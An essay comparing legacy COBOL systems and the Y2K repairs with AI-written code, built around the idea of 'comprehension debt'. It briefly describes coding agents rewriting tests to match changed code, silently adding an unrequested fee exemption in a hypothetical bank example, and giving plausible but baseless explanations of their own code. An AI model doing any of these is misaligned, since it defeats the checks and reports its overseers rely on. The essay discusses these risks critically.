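# What COBOL predicts about software that no living person understands

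## COBOL, AI-written code and the idea of comprehension debt

COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language) is a programming language for business records. A committee of computer makers and US government users designed it in 1959, and over the following decades banks, insurers and government agencies wrote their payroll, accounts, benefits and tax programs in it. Many of those programs still run, but most of the people who wrote them have retired or died, and the institutions that depend on them often employ nobody who can explain why a particular rule is in the code. Since about 2025, AI-written code has raised a similar worry. AI systems now write a large share of new code and increasingly repair it, and no person has ever read some of that code closely.

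### COBOL and the machines it runs on

A typical COBOL program reads a file of records, one for each customer or taxpayer, applies a set of rules to each record and writes out the results. COBOL statements resemble English (ADD INTEREST TO BALANCE is a valid statement) because the language's designers wanted non-programmers to be able to follow them. COBOL does arithmetic in decimal, so sums of money come out right to the penny.

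Most of these programs run on mainframes, large central computers built to process huge numbers of transactions without stopping. During the day, a bank's mainframe may handle card payments and withdrawals as they arrive. Overnight, it runs batches of routine jobs, such as adding interest to every savings account.

COBOL still supports work that the US government cannot suspend. The evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) examined 69 old systems that 24 agencies had put forward as most in need of modernisation, and picked out the 11 in greatest need. Eight of the 11 use outdated programming languages. Both of the Treasury's systems on the list, 59 and 51 years old, run on COBOL and assembly language, a notation close to the machine's own instructions. Eight in 11 is not a rate for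 federal software as a whole, because GAO counted age and old languages among the reasons for listing a system, and the report did not cover banks. The National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* quotes an earlier GAO description of a COBOL and assembly system that holds taxpayer data. Many processes at the IRS, the US tax authority, depend on that system's output directly or indirectly.

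That dependence largely explains why such programs last. Anyone who replaces the taxpayer file has to change, or at least retest, everything that reads from it while tax collection continues. A replacement is expensive and brings a new risk of failure, while the old program gives acceptable answers most nights. Institutions also don't have to replace old programs to get new hardware, because mainframe makers have kept new machines able to run them. Both Treasury systems still have supported hardware and software, but fewer and fewer programmers have the skills to maintain COBOL and assembly code.

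A legacy system is an old system that an organisation still depends on and finds hard to change or replace. Legacy systems are expensive to maintain. The US federal government spends over $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies have typically reported spending about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing IT. Modernising these systems is also slow. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten critical systems that GAO singled out in 2019.

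### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs, tests and corrects code over many steps with little human input. It combines a language model with tools that programmers use, such as file search, an editor and a command line.

Suppose a developer at a bank asks an AI coding agent to stop charging a late fee when a public holiday delayed the customer's payment. The agent searches the bank's code for the fee calculation, edits the relevant files and runs the result. If the program crashes or a check fails, the agent receives the error message and edits the code again. This may repeat dozens of times. The developer then receives the finished change with a short summary, and accepts it or sends it back with comments. The process never requires the developer to read the code.

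Software teams have long put two checks between a change and the live system, and both matter more when an agent writes the code. One is code review, in which someone other than the author reads and approves a change before it is used. Review catches mistakes, but in *Comprehension Debt* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani stresses that it also exposes hidden assumptions, reveals conflicts with earlier design decisions, and spreads knowledge of the system among the people who will maintain it. He adds that this used to work because code was slow to write, so a senior engineer could review it faster than a junior one could produce it. A junior engineer using an agent can now produce code faster than a senior one can examine it critically.

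The other check is a test suite, a set of automatic checks that a program gives the expected result for chosen inputs. For the late fee, one test might supply a payment that arrives the day after a public holiday and expect no charge, and another might supply a payment ten days late and expect the full charge. A computer can run thousands of such tests in minutes, and the agent also uses them to find out whether its edits worked. But a suite covers only what somebody thought to check. Osmani gives the example of an item on a screen that turns completely transparent when the user drags it, which nobody would think to test for. Agents can also edit the tests as well as the code. If an agent changes how a program behaves and then rewrites several hundred tests to match, passing those tests shows that the code and the tests agree, but doesn't show that either is what the institution wanted.

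### How much code AI now writes

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports from the company's stock-market prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, while engineers increasingly direct and review the work. The prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes, or give the share of code that goes into use without human edits. The figure depends on what is counted. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company said earlier in 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering its production codebase, and reached 90% only by including scripts and experimental code. The change was quick on either count, since the production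 share was in the low single digits before February 2025.

The volume of code may matter more than the percentage. In the three months to the end of September 2026, Anthropic's average daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Whatever the company counts as code, an engineer responsible for 45 times as much of it cannot read each line as carefully as in 2024.

Anthropic is not a typical employer of programmers, because it builds the tool and is, by its own account, one of the most intensive users of its own technology. Google comes fairly close. AI generated 75% of its new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The shares are lower further from the AI companies. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), more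 than 15,000 professional developers around the world estimated how they had produced the previous month's code. On average, they attributed about 47% of it entirely to agents, 38% to their own writing with some AI help, and 27% to their own unaided work. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Only about 22% of developers left more than four-fifths of their code to agents. Organisations have moved more slowly than individuals. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, found that about two in ten organisations were expanding coding agents beyond trials, as were 31% of the larger ones.

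EconoTimes points out that these sources cannot give an industry-wide share, because each covers a different population and defines AI-written code differently. JetBrains also asked developers who or what had written their code but not whether anyone had read it, an omission that bears more directly on the comparison with COBOL.

### Comprehension debt

The term comprehension debt is modeled on technical debt, which goes back to the programmer Ward Cunningham. A developer takes on technical debt by, for example, copying a block of code into three places in a hurry instead of writing one shared version. That saves an hour now, but every later change to the block takes three edits. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2025) describes the principal of this debt as the work needed to clean up the code, and the interest as the extra effort and risk that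 everyone bears until somebody does it.

Jason Gorman, founder of Codemanship, wrote about comprehension debt in September 2025. *Comprehension Debt* (Duncan, 2025) relays his idea that a team accumulates this debt when it produces code faster than its members can understand it. Duncan adds that the code is often good, even elegant, and that the problem is how fast it is produced. Gorman's remedy is fairly conservative. In the SE Radio episode *Jason Gorman on the Effective Use of AI for Software Development* (2026), he discussed why established practices such as test-driven development and continuous review become more important with AI assistance.

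A near-synonym, "cognitive debt", was in circulation within weeks. In October 2025 Simon Willison's blog (2025) carried a complaint about the "cognitive debt" of coding with language models and about reviewers becoming "the first layer of quality control instead of one of the last". Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, gave the fullest early account of the idea in February 2026. She wrote that technical debt lives in the code and cognitive debt in developers' minds. Even where an agent's code would be easy to follow, the people responsible for it may no longer know what the program is meant to do or how to change it. She drew on Peter Naur, who had argued decades earlier that a program is a theory its developers hold.

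Storey's example is a student team she taught. By week seven or eight, the students could not make simple changes without breaking something else. They blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. Storey allows that the code may also have been messy, so the example does not clearly separate the two debts. She attributes the team's loss of understanding to haste and does not mention AI.

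The bank's late fee is a clearer example. Suppose the agent's change is tidy, with short functions and sensible names, and passes every test. One line waives the fee for any account less than 32 days old. The developer never asked for that, and the reviewer approved it late in the day along with forty other changes. A year later, nobody at the bank knows whether the line reflects a regulation, an old promise to new customers or a guess by the model. The code has almost no technical debt because it needs no cleaning up. But when the bank wants to revise its fees, the team does not know whether it may delete the line, and the bank cannot explain to a regulator why some customers paid and others did not.

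Comprehension debt is hard to see coming. Osmani, who adopted Gorman's term in March 2026 and treats the two names as interchangeable, writes that it leaves a codebase looking healthy, whereas technical debt shows up as slow builds and tangled dependencies. Vivek Kant's *Cognitive Debt* describes how people patch code they do not understand, one urgent fix at a time, until the code itself becomes a mess. If Kant is right, comprehension debt eventually produces technical debt, and the visible symptoms arrive late.

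How much debt a system carries depends on the definition. Osmani measures the gap between all the code in a system and the part that any human being genuinely understands, which would make every unread line a debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 practitioner sources from October 2026, defines cognitive debt more narrowly, as the accumulated gap between the understanding available to an individual or team and the understanding that their present or future work requires. The narrower definition is better. Programmers have always relied on libraries they never read, mostly without harm, and one person's ignorance matters little if a colleague knows the answer. Tavantzis and colleagues note that recent research tends to use "comprehension debt" for individuals and "cognitive debt" for groups, but both terms describe the same kind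 of gap. Comprehension debt is therefore the gap between what people understand about a system and what they need to understand to change it, repair it or answer for it. Nobody can measure it exactly in advance, because the need depends on what the institution will later have to do.

By this definition, the owners of old COBOL programs also have comprehension debt, but they acquired it differently. The blog post *50% Faster Code, 0% Better Understanding* argues that somebody understood legacy code when they wrote it and that this understanding faded as people left, while AI-written code may start out with nobody who fully understands it.

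### The argument from precedent

Gregg Aldana of Appian, a business software vendor, warns in TechRadar's *Are we vibe coding our way to a new legacy crisis?* that AI may create the next generation of legacy systems, only much faster. The developer David Silva (2026) already calls unexplained AI-written code "the new shape of legacy code". The argument is that institutions that lost their understanding of COBOL programs found them expensive to change and hard to leave, so institutions that never understood their AI-written programs will reach the same position sooner. This argument holds only if the loss of understanding itself caused much of the trouble with COBOL, as opposed to ageing hardware or a shortage of people who know the language. It also holds only if coding agents cannot supply the missing understanding when an institution needs it.

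## Why a program can outlast everyone's understanding of it

Computer scientists were explaining why losing understanding of software is harmful in itself long before COBOL's programmers began to retire. The earliest of these arguments is about as old as COBOL. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made it in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he granted that people can probably work out eventually how any machine they build behaves, but he worried that they would do so too late. If working it out takes longer than the machine needs to finish its task, criticism may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". He imagined a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.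 The owner could have switched the factory off at any time, but he didn't know that he should.

Wiener mostly had learning machines in mind, such as draughts programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. His point about delay also applies to an old payroll program that learns nothing. A benefits program can apply a wrong rule to every claim in one night, and the staff may need months to find out why if none of them knows the code. Wiener does not explain how an institution loses that knowledge when its own people wrote the program.

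*On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) attributes the problem to staff turnover. Its author, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, was writing about the huge programs on which governments and armed forces had come to rely. Teams build such a system over many years, and most of the original programmers have left or moved on to other work by the time it comes into use. An institution therefore starts to depend on the system at about the time when nobody can explain how it works any more. Weizenbaum argued that the institution then makes decisions by rules that no one knows explicitly, and that those rules become immune to change, because anyone who alters the system substantially without understanding it will probably break it. He thought that some operating systems and compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions) had already reached this point.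 Nobody liked certain operating systems, but too many people depended on them to get rid of them.

In Weizenbaum's account, even a large program can be open to criticism if it rests on a theory. He contrasted the patchwork systems with Mathlab, which could do more applied mathematics than many applied mathematicians. A user who doubts one of Mathlab's results can check it against a mathematical theory that exists outside the program. A patchwork of programming tricks has no such theory behind it, so its users have nothing to check the output against. In his account, officials go on believing that they make policy while nobody answers for what the machine produces. His evidence is thin, though, because he named target selection in Vietnam and Pentagon war games as examples but described neither in detail.

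### Incomprehensible to whom, and for what purpose

In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised at MIT, Ronni Rosenberg (1980) argued that incomprehensibility depends on what someone is using a system for and the standard by which they judge it, and is not a property of the system itself. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who try to modify it. Comprehension debt is relative in the same way, since one person can understand a system well enough to rely on it in normal use but not well enough to risk changing it.

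Rosenberg counted the people who design, maintain and use a system as part of it, and one of her cases shows why. When Bank of America's designers set out to computerise its work in the late 1960s, they discovered that no complete set of rules governed banking. Staff had handled anything unusual informally, often case by case. The designers had to create rules before they could write programs, and those rules changed the bank by discouraging staff from using their own judgement about a client. Someone who reads such a program decades later can find the rules, but not the practice they replaced or the reasons the designers chose them.

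Rosenberg was most concerned about trust. Users of a large system can either redo the computer's work or accept its output, and they usually accept it because redoing the work costs too much. She quotes John Kemeny, then president of Dartmouth College, who remarked that a well-paid employee cannot afford to spend a week doing by hand what a computer does in five minutes. So users stop checking, and their reliance turns into unjustified trust, even if the output is correct. A program that nobody understands may calculate pensions correctly for thirty years, but its users have no good way of noticing when it goes wrong. Rosenberg thought trust could also be justified, as with MACSYMA, a very large program for solving calculus problems, whose users could detect its mistakes because they knew calculus. She considered several technical remedies for incomprehensible systems, including program verification,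 but thought that most of them dealt only with the program, not the rest of the system.

### What Naur meant by the theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur tried to say exactly what knowledge leaves with the programmers, which neither Weizenbaum nor Rosenberg does. He argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up as they work, and that the code and its documents are secondary.

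He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person has a theory if they can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Knowing the general principles is not enough. A student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration does not have Newton's theory until they can recognise that a pendulum and a planet are both cases of it.

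A programmer who has the theory of a program can therefore do three things. They can explain which real-world activity each part of the code matches, and where the code handles a given activity or why it doesn't. They can say why each part is as it is. And when somebody asks for a change, they can see which existing feature it resembles, and so where it belongs in the code. In the bank's late-fee program, for instance, such a programmer might know that the code leaves out cheques because another department handles them, that new accounts are exempt because of an old advertising promise, and that a delay over a public holiday is much like the postal strike the code already allows for.

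A team can write much of this down, and Naur didn't object to documents. But he argued that programmers also need to see how a new demand resembles an existing feature. He thought they do this the way people recognise a face, a tune or the taste of a wine, without being able to state the criteria they use. Rules don't help, because a programmer would need further rules for applying them, and so on without end.

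In Naur's main example, a team he calls group A had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly larger version of the same language, on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Group B received the full annotated code, a great deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. But several of its major proposals for adding the new features ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. Group B had instead planned patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

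Other programmers later took over group B's compiler and worked on it without help from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions of many kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

A second example is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The maker's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for years, since it was being designed. They diagnosed faults from memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the maker, yet they regularly ran into difficulties that the fault-finders solved easily.

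These are anecdotes, some secondhand, and Naur had no comparison group. Group B may have skimmed the documents. The cases support the claim that good documents often fail to pass on a design, even to capable and motivated readers, which is a weaker claim than the one Naur made.

Naur considered a program alive as long as a team that has its theory keeps control of all changes to it. The program dies when that team breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, so its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Many COBOL programs are dead in this sense, and an AI-written program that no person has studied was never alive. New programmers can keep a program alive, but Naur thought they had to work closely with people who already had the theory, much as a pupil learns a musical instrument under a teacher.

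Naur also held that nobody can revive a program from its documents alone, which he called "strictly impossible". The software engineer Sean Goedecke has suggested that Naur was wrong about this, and CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) defends Naur against him. Whether Naur was right depends on which part of the theory one wants back. A new team can read and run the late-fee code and find out in a day that it waives the fee for accounts less than 32 days old. They can't learn why from the code unless somebody wrote the reason down there, and Wolko, in *AI as a mirror*, observes that the "why" behind decisions is usually invisible in existing systems. Naur expected that a revived theory might differ from the original and conflict with parts of the code. An institution may be able to keep a program working with only a rebuilt theory, but it may need the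 original reason if it has to defend one of the program's rules in court.

Naur advised throwing a dead program away and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more than reviving the old one and possibly less. He gave no figures, and his estimate looks optimistic when dozens of other programs read data from the old one, as they do with the IRS's taxpayer data.

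### How understanding goes out of date

A team can also stop understanding a program without anyone leaving. Meir Lehman, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, studied how large programs change over time, beginning with OS/360, an IBM operating system. His paper *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* discusses eight "laws" that he formulated over some twenty years for programs that do a job in the real world. Three of them explain why a team must keep renewing its knowledge of a program. A program in use becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. Each adaptation adds connections between the parts, so complexity rises unless somebody works to reduce it, which takes effort away from new features. Every program also contains assumptions about the world, many of them unstated, and these become false as the world changes. The late-fee program might assume that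 no payment ever arrives on a Sunday. Once customers can pay by phone at any hour, a programmer who remembers the code perfectly still has an outdated theory of it.

Under the fifth law, as Lehman, Ramil and colleagues formulate it in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (1997), everyone involved with a system, including its sales staff and users, must keep their mastery of it, and excessive growth diminishes that mastery. They infer that the average growth from one release to the next stays roughly constant. If the speed at which people could learn a program used to limit its growth in this way, coding agents now allow it to grow faster without helping people learn it any faster.

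"Law" is too strong a word for the evidence, as critics told Lehman early on. He conceded that the laws came from about five systems, with at most about twenty data points each, and did not yet have statistically significant support. Lehman and colleagues later added a financial transaction system that grew from 977 modules to 2,699 over 21 releases, and concluded cautiously that the data did not contradict the laws. The fifth law's claim about mastery is a plausible explanation of a growth curve, but these studies did not test it, because they measured the size of releases and not what anybody understood.

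The history of OS/360 also contradicts Weizenbaum's claim that such systems are immune to change. Lehman's data cover some 26 releases and sub-releases. The system grew steadily until about the twenty-first, then erratically, and gave way to two successors. Weizenbaum was more accurate elsewhere in his article, where he wrote that such systems become unmodifiable except in that they can grow. The bank's programmers can always add another exemption to the late fee, but they are afraid to delete one that nobody can explain.

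### Is shared knowledge enough?

These arguments may seem to ask for a level of understanding that nobody has ever had. Levy points out in a thesis on the subject that an expert may be able to trace every path through a single function, but no one person can know hundreds of thousands of lines in such detail. Levy and Feitelson's *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, which draws on interviews with experienced developers, architects and managers, treats understanding a system as a different activity from understanding code. In *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, Goedecke guesses that engineers on large codebases with high staff turnover would think complete understanding obviously impossible and say they do the best they can in their own area.

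Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026) extends the objection to technology in general with a story from the MIT engineering professor Louis Bucciarelli. At a conference, Bucciarelli heard a sociologist complain that fewer than 20 percent of Americans knew how their telephone worked. He wondered whether he knew himself, and then whether the speaker knew how the network routes long-distance calls and suppresses echoes, how rival companies share the lines, or how regulators affect any of this. The telephones worked, though Bucciarelli doubted that anyone knew all of it.

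All of this is consistent with Naur, who described what a single programmer with the theory can do but made the life of a program depend on a team that has it. Storey describes the theory of a program as fragments spread over many minds, sometimes thousands. Knowledge spread this way works only under certain conditions, which a reader's comment on the same blog post illustrates. In 1977 the reader was helping to build an early digital telephone switch. The programmers had failed to reduce a century of telephone engineering to a tidy design, so the project borrowed a veteran engineer called George. All day they went to his office to ask what happens next when one old device sends a certain signal to another. George answered from memory or from his binders, and they put the answer into the code. The programmers could do without a full understanding of telephony because George had the part they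 lacked and they knew where to find him.

Another comment, which links to a post by the strategy writer Simon Wardley, argues that code from language models breaks this arrangement. An executive who never looks at code relies on managers, who rely on senior developers, who check the work of juniors. Somebody in that chain, possibly at an outside supplier, understands the code or could recover that understanding. Developers who accept generated code without reading it also delegate the understanding, and nobody further down the chain has it.

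The effort needed to recover an understanding of a system varies widely. The engineering blog Made of Bugs cites outsiders who worked out and documented the internals of processors and of Apple's macOS, so specialists can examine even layers that most programmers never see. These were massive efforts by engineers at the top of their field. An institution can sometimes recover its lost knowledge in the same way, but this may take a long time, which was Wiener's worry.

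Agents may also stop a team from renewing the knowledge it shares. According to a passage Willison (2026) posted on his blog, friction used to help renew it. A developer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code usually had to read it and ask the colleague about it, and both learned more as a result. With an agent, the developer can make the change without asking anyone.

### The comparison with compilers

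Hardly anybody reads the machine code that a compiler produces, and nobody calls that a debt. In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar sees coding agents as the next step in a long progression from rewiring vacuum tubes to punched cards to modern languages. Each step let programmers forget some details, and a good abstraction lets them do so safely. If the progression continues, a written specification will take over source code's current role, and people will regenerate the code from it whenever they need to. Haldar thinks this has already happened for some kinds of application.

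Unlike a compiler, an agent decides some of what the program does. The definition of a programming language settles what each line of source code must do, so a correct compiler doesn't change the bank's rules. A programmer puzzled by the machine code can find the full rule in the source. But a request to stop charging late fees after public holidays leaves many details unspecified, and the agent has to fill them in. In doing so, it could add an exemption for new accounts. Rereading the request wouldn't explain the exemption, because the request never mentioned new accounts.

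Rosenberg's definition also explains why programmers can live with compilers they do not understand. Weizenbaum put some compilers on his list of incomprehensible systems, and programmers without the theory slowly ruined the one in Naur's example. Yet people who only use a compiler can trust it, because the language definition lets them predict what it will do, just as calculus let MACSYMA's users predict its results. People who have to change a compiler need to understand its insides, and so does a bank that alters its own late-fee program.

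Haldar accepts that agents are not compilers yet. In most cases, he writes, nobody can throw away agent-written code and confidently regenerate the program from its specification. But even if that becomes possible, people will still have to understand the specification. Bank of America's designers found no complete set of banking rules to work from. A specification that settled every question about late fees would contain most of the decisions now in the code, and somebody would need to know the reasons for them.

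### Can an AI hold the theory?

Perhaps the bank can ask an agent. Agents can summarise what a change did and how, as Storey notes, and they don't retire. Naur would have rejected the idea because he thought a program's theory was inextricably bound to human beings. But he defined a theory by what its holder can do, and he confined it to people mainly because he thought no set of rules could capture the similarity between a new demand and an old feature. That is a good argument against machines that follow rules written by their programmers, but it doesn't settle whether a language model, which learns similarities from a vast number of examples, can have a theory. That depends on whether agents can explain, justify and change programs as well as someone who has the theory.

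Wespiser (2026) describes several changes to an existing program in which an agent made reasonable local edits but missed how the whole system behaved. One task was to speed up a routine that did unnecessary checks on a list of machines. The agent looked for a place inside the routine to add a condition that would skip those checks, but the routine had no information about which machines had changed. The code that called the routine did, so the right fix was to pass it the list of changed machines. Group B made a similar mistake with Naur's compiler. This similarity suggests that the agent was working like a capable newcomer, and that a better agent, or the same one with more guidance, might do what group A did.

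Getting better at reading code won't recover a reason that nobody recorded. If the bank asks why new accounts are exempt from the fee, an agent can give a fluent answer even if it has no basis for one. The comment linked to Wardley criticizes language models for this, saying they generate plausible explanations for code they have already produced. The bank could guard against this by keeping the instructions and notes from the session in which the agent wrote the line, but those will help only if there was a reason for it.

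Even if the agent's explanations are correct, the bank's managers still have to decide which fees they want and answer for them to customers and regulators. They also need to know enough to judge what the agent tells them. Otherwise they have replaced unjustified trust in the program with unjustified trust in the agent. This would be a small instance of what researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions come to need them less.

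Haldar thinks that forgetting can still be worthwhile. He points out that people in finance call debt leverage because it magnifies gains as well as losses. A family takes out a mortgage to buy a house decades before it could pay cash, and a startup that doesn't yet know whether anyone wants its product is right to ship untidy code, and perhaps even code its developers don't fully understand. He thinks people need to understand the right layer at the right time, well enough to make the decision in front of them, a position similar to Rosenberg's.

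Haldar is less comfortable with the way developers work now. He draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial process control, which describes how automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled, and leaves them to step in during rare emergencies they have had little practice handling. Similarly, a developer who supervises coding agents has to catch occasional serious mistakes without having done the work that would have taught them how the program works. He describes this as "enough automation to create distance, not enough automation to create trust".

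Leverage suits a startup better than a bank or a tax authority. If the startup's product fails, its owners can abandon the code, and they bear much of the loss themselves. A tax authority cannot abandon its taxpayer records, and its mistakes harm taxpayers who never agreed to the risk.

Agents make it easier to replace a dead program, as Naur recommended, because they can write the new one quickly. But he assumed that the new team would solve the problem itself and build its own theory along the way. If an agent solves the problem instead, the bank gets a new program but still employs nobody who can explain it.

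## What the COBOL record shows and what it predicts

Alan Greenspan, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, wrote computer programs in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1998 he reportedly told Congress that he used to be proud of saving a little space by leaving the "19" off each year, and that it never occurred to him or his colleagues that the programs would last more than a few years. They documented the programs very poorly, and he expected to have a "terribly difficult time" if he ever had to work through his own code again. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international year 2000 consulting for several years in the 1990s, repeated this testimony in a lecture, *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017). Naur thought that a program died when its team broke up, but Greenspan had apparently lost much of the theory of his programs while he was still alive, employed and willing to talk about them.

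### How institutions lost track of their programs

COBOL programs became obscure gradually. Programmers patched them for decades to keep up with new laws and products, and the code contains the results of their decisions but not the reasons. By 2020, Wisconsin's unemployment benefits system had grown to about 8.6 million lines after 50 years of updates, according to *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026), a paper by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Someone who read 50 lines a minute would need about 2,900 hours, nearly a year and a half of full-time work, to read it once.

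Programmers also handled dates in their own ways. *The Year 2000 Problem* (Smith, Müller and Tilley, 1997), a guide for managers from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, warned that one application might contain 40 to 50 different date formats. Some programmers typed dates directly into the code. Others gave one field several names or put dates in the separate scripts that control which jobs a mainframe runs.

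When those programmers left, nobody remained who could explain their habits. Thomas once addressed 60 departmental IT directors from one of the hundred largest groups of companies on the London Stock Exchange. None was confident that they could rebuild their department's key systems without introducing errors. They typically explained that programmers had made many corrections and improvements on copies in their own directories, had documented none of them, and had since left. Experienced staff were scarce in the late 1990s and could earn more by changing jobs, so turnover was very high.

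Documentation might have made up for some of these departures, but people often changed the code without updating the documents, and some systems had no documents at all. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found that many organisations documented their old systems for the first time during the year 2000 repairs.

Some institutions had lost even the source code. A mainframe runs only the compiled version of a program, the executable, so an institution may not notice that the source code is missing until somebody has to change the program. Interviews by Smith and colleagues suggested that some organisations could not access up to 20% of their source code, though that figure comes from a few practitioners and describes the worst-off organisations. Still, the problem was common enough for the Source Recovery Company, in Conyers,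 Georgia, to build a business on reconstructing missing COBOL source from executables. It guaranteed that the new version would behave like the old one, but reconstruction can't recover the programmers' comments, because compilers discard them.

The hardest rules to recover had never existed outside the program. Thomas describes how programmers marked the last record in a file by giving it the year 99, which sorted it to the end and seemed too far off to matter. Some used the year 00 to mark records that the program should ignore. A clerk looking at such a file would see an ordinary date, and could learn that 99 meant "stop reading here" only from the code or the person who wrote it.

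David Brown managed the group responsible for Bank of New York Mellon's 112,500 COBOL programs, which contained 343 million lines of code. In IT World Canada's *Brain drain*, he said that many of the people who had built the programs would retire within several years. He worried about hiring COBOL programmers, but he worried more about losing what the retiring ones knew about the bank's business.

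### Did nobody understand these systems?

The record does not establish that any named system was running without a living person who understood it. The closest evidence is that Thomas's 60 directors doubted they could rebuild their systems. That is a different problem, and many of the programmers who had left were presumably working elsewhere and may still have understood the systems.

Partial knowledge of these systems usually survived. Before 2000, companies brought programmers out of retirement to revisit systems that they and their colleagues had written decades earlier. The US government also let agencies re-employ federal retirees for year 2000 work without the usual cut in their salary or military annuity, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). Brown's bank still employed some of the builders when he gave his interview. And where the source code existed, anyone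 with the time to read it could find out exactly what the program did.

The evidence indicates that many institutions employed nobody who could explain a whole system, and often did not know what systems they had. There may well have been systems that nobody understood, since institutions rarely disclose their ignorance, but the evidence does not establish this. The chair of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion told GAO that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before the repairs began. An agency that doesn't know what programs it has can hardly know who understands them. For the agency, this may be nearly as bad as having no such people, at least until it has time to search for them.

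### The year 2000 repairs

The year 2000 gave institutions a reason to search their old code. In the early 1960s, memory for a large IBM computer cost around $1 per byte and each record had to fit onto punched cards with 80 columns, so programmers saved space by storing 1965 as 65. They expected the problem to disappear as owners replaced their machines and programs, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Many owners kept the programs, and by the mid-1990s they faced a date when calculations involving years would start to go wrong. The work that followed is the largest known attempt to read code whose authors had gone.

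Institutions first had to find out what software they owned. Smith and colleagues expected this inventory to take three to six months and called it surprisingly difficult. Listing the running programs was manageable, but institutions also had to find the exact source code for each one, and they might have several versions of the same program in use. Some organisations started late. In January 1998, less than two years before the deadline, GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration still had an incomplete inventory of its most important systems.

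Programmers then searched the source for dates, beginning with software that looked for words such as "year", "age" or "policy-period". This missed dates with unhelpful names and flagged things that were not dates, so each organisation had to build up its own list of naming habits and exceptions. A second technique, called slicing, traced how a value moved through the program. A programmer could trace a customer's age back to the date of birth and current date used to calculate it, or trace a date forward to everything that depended on it, such as the interest due or the day a policy expires. Software did much of the tracing, but people had to decide what each result meant for the business.

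The search usually found more faulty code than managers had expected. One practitioner told Smith and colleagues that he offered organisations a free trial analysis of a million lines of their code, and that it always found several orders of magnitude more faulty lines than the chief information officer had estimated. Programmers often had to change as much as 10% of an application's source code.

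Testing took at least half the effort, according to a common estimate at the time, while the inventory, search and repair together took about 30%. Programmers normally test a changed program by running it on old data and comparing the output with the old results. But most databases held no dates after 2000, so people had no old results to compare with and had to check the answers by hand. Some institutions tested their systems by setting the clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out and the time clocks stopped working, so the company could not have paid its staff. Much of that equipment probably had nothing to do with COBOL, but the trial shows how little even a well-run company knew about which of its operations depended on a date.

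#### What the work cost

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the repairs, of which the federal government spent a little over $8 billion. Worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion, but Thomas considers the evidence for them poor. Companies raised their own cost forecasts as the work went on. AT&T's went from $300 million to $900 million and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million, according to figures the Senate committee collected in 1999.

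Over the same period, the price of repairing a line of code fell. In 1996 consultants quoted $1 to $2 a line and expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998 because programmers were becoming scarce. Thomas says it dropped to a few pennies instead, as automated tools became fast and accurate. Forecasts of the total cost may have risen anyway because companies kept finding more to repair and test.

These sums overstate how much lost understanding cost. A bank whose programmers knew every line would still have had to change the dates and test the results. The money also paid for new equipment that some institutions would have bought eventually. But hardly any of the cost came from COBOL as a language. Smith and colleagues found that most of the repair tools were for common business languages such as COBOL, and programmers working in rarer languages had to make many of the changes by hand. Much of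 the labour went into finding out what the institution had and where the dates were, and a team with an up-to-date theory of its programs would already have known much of this.

#### What happened in 2000

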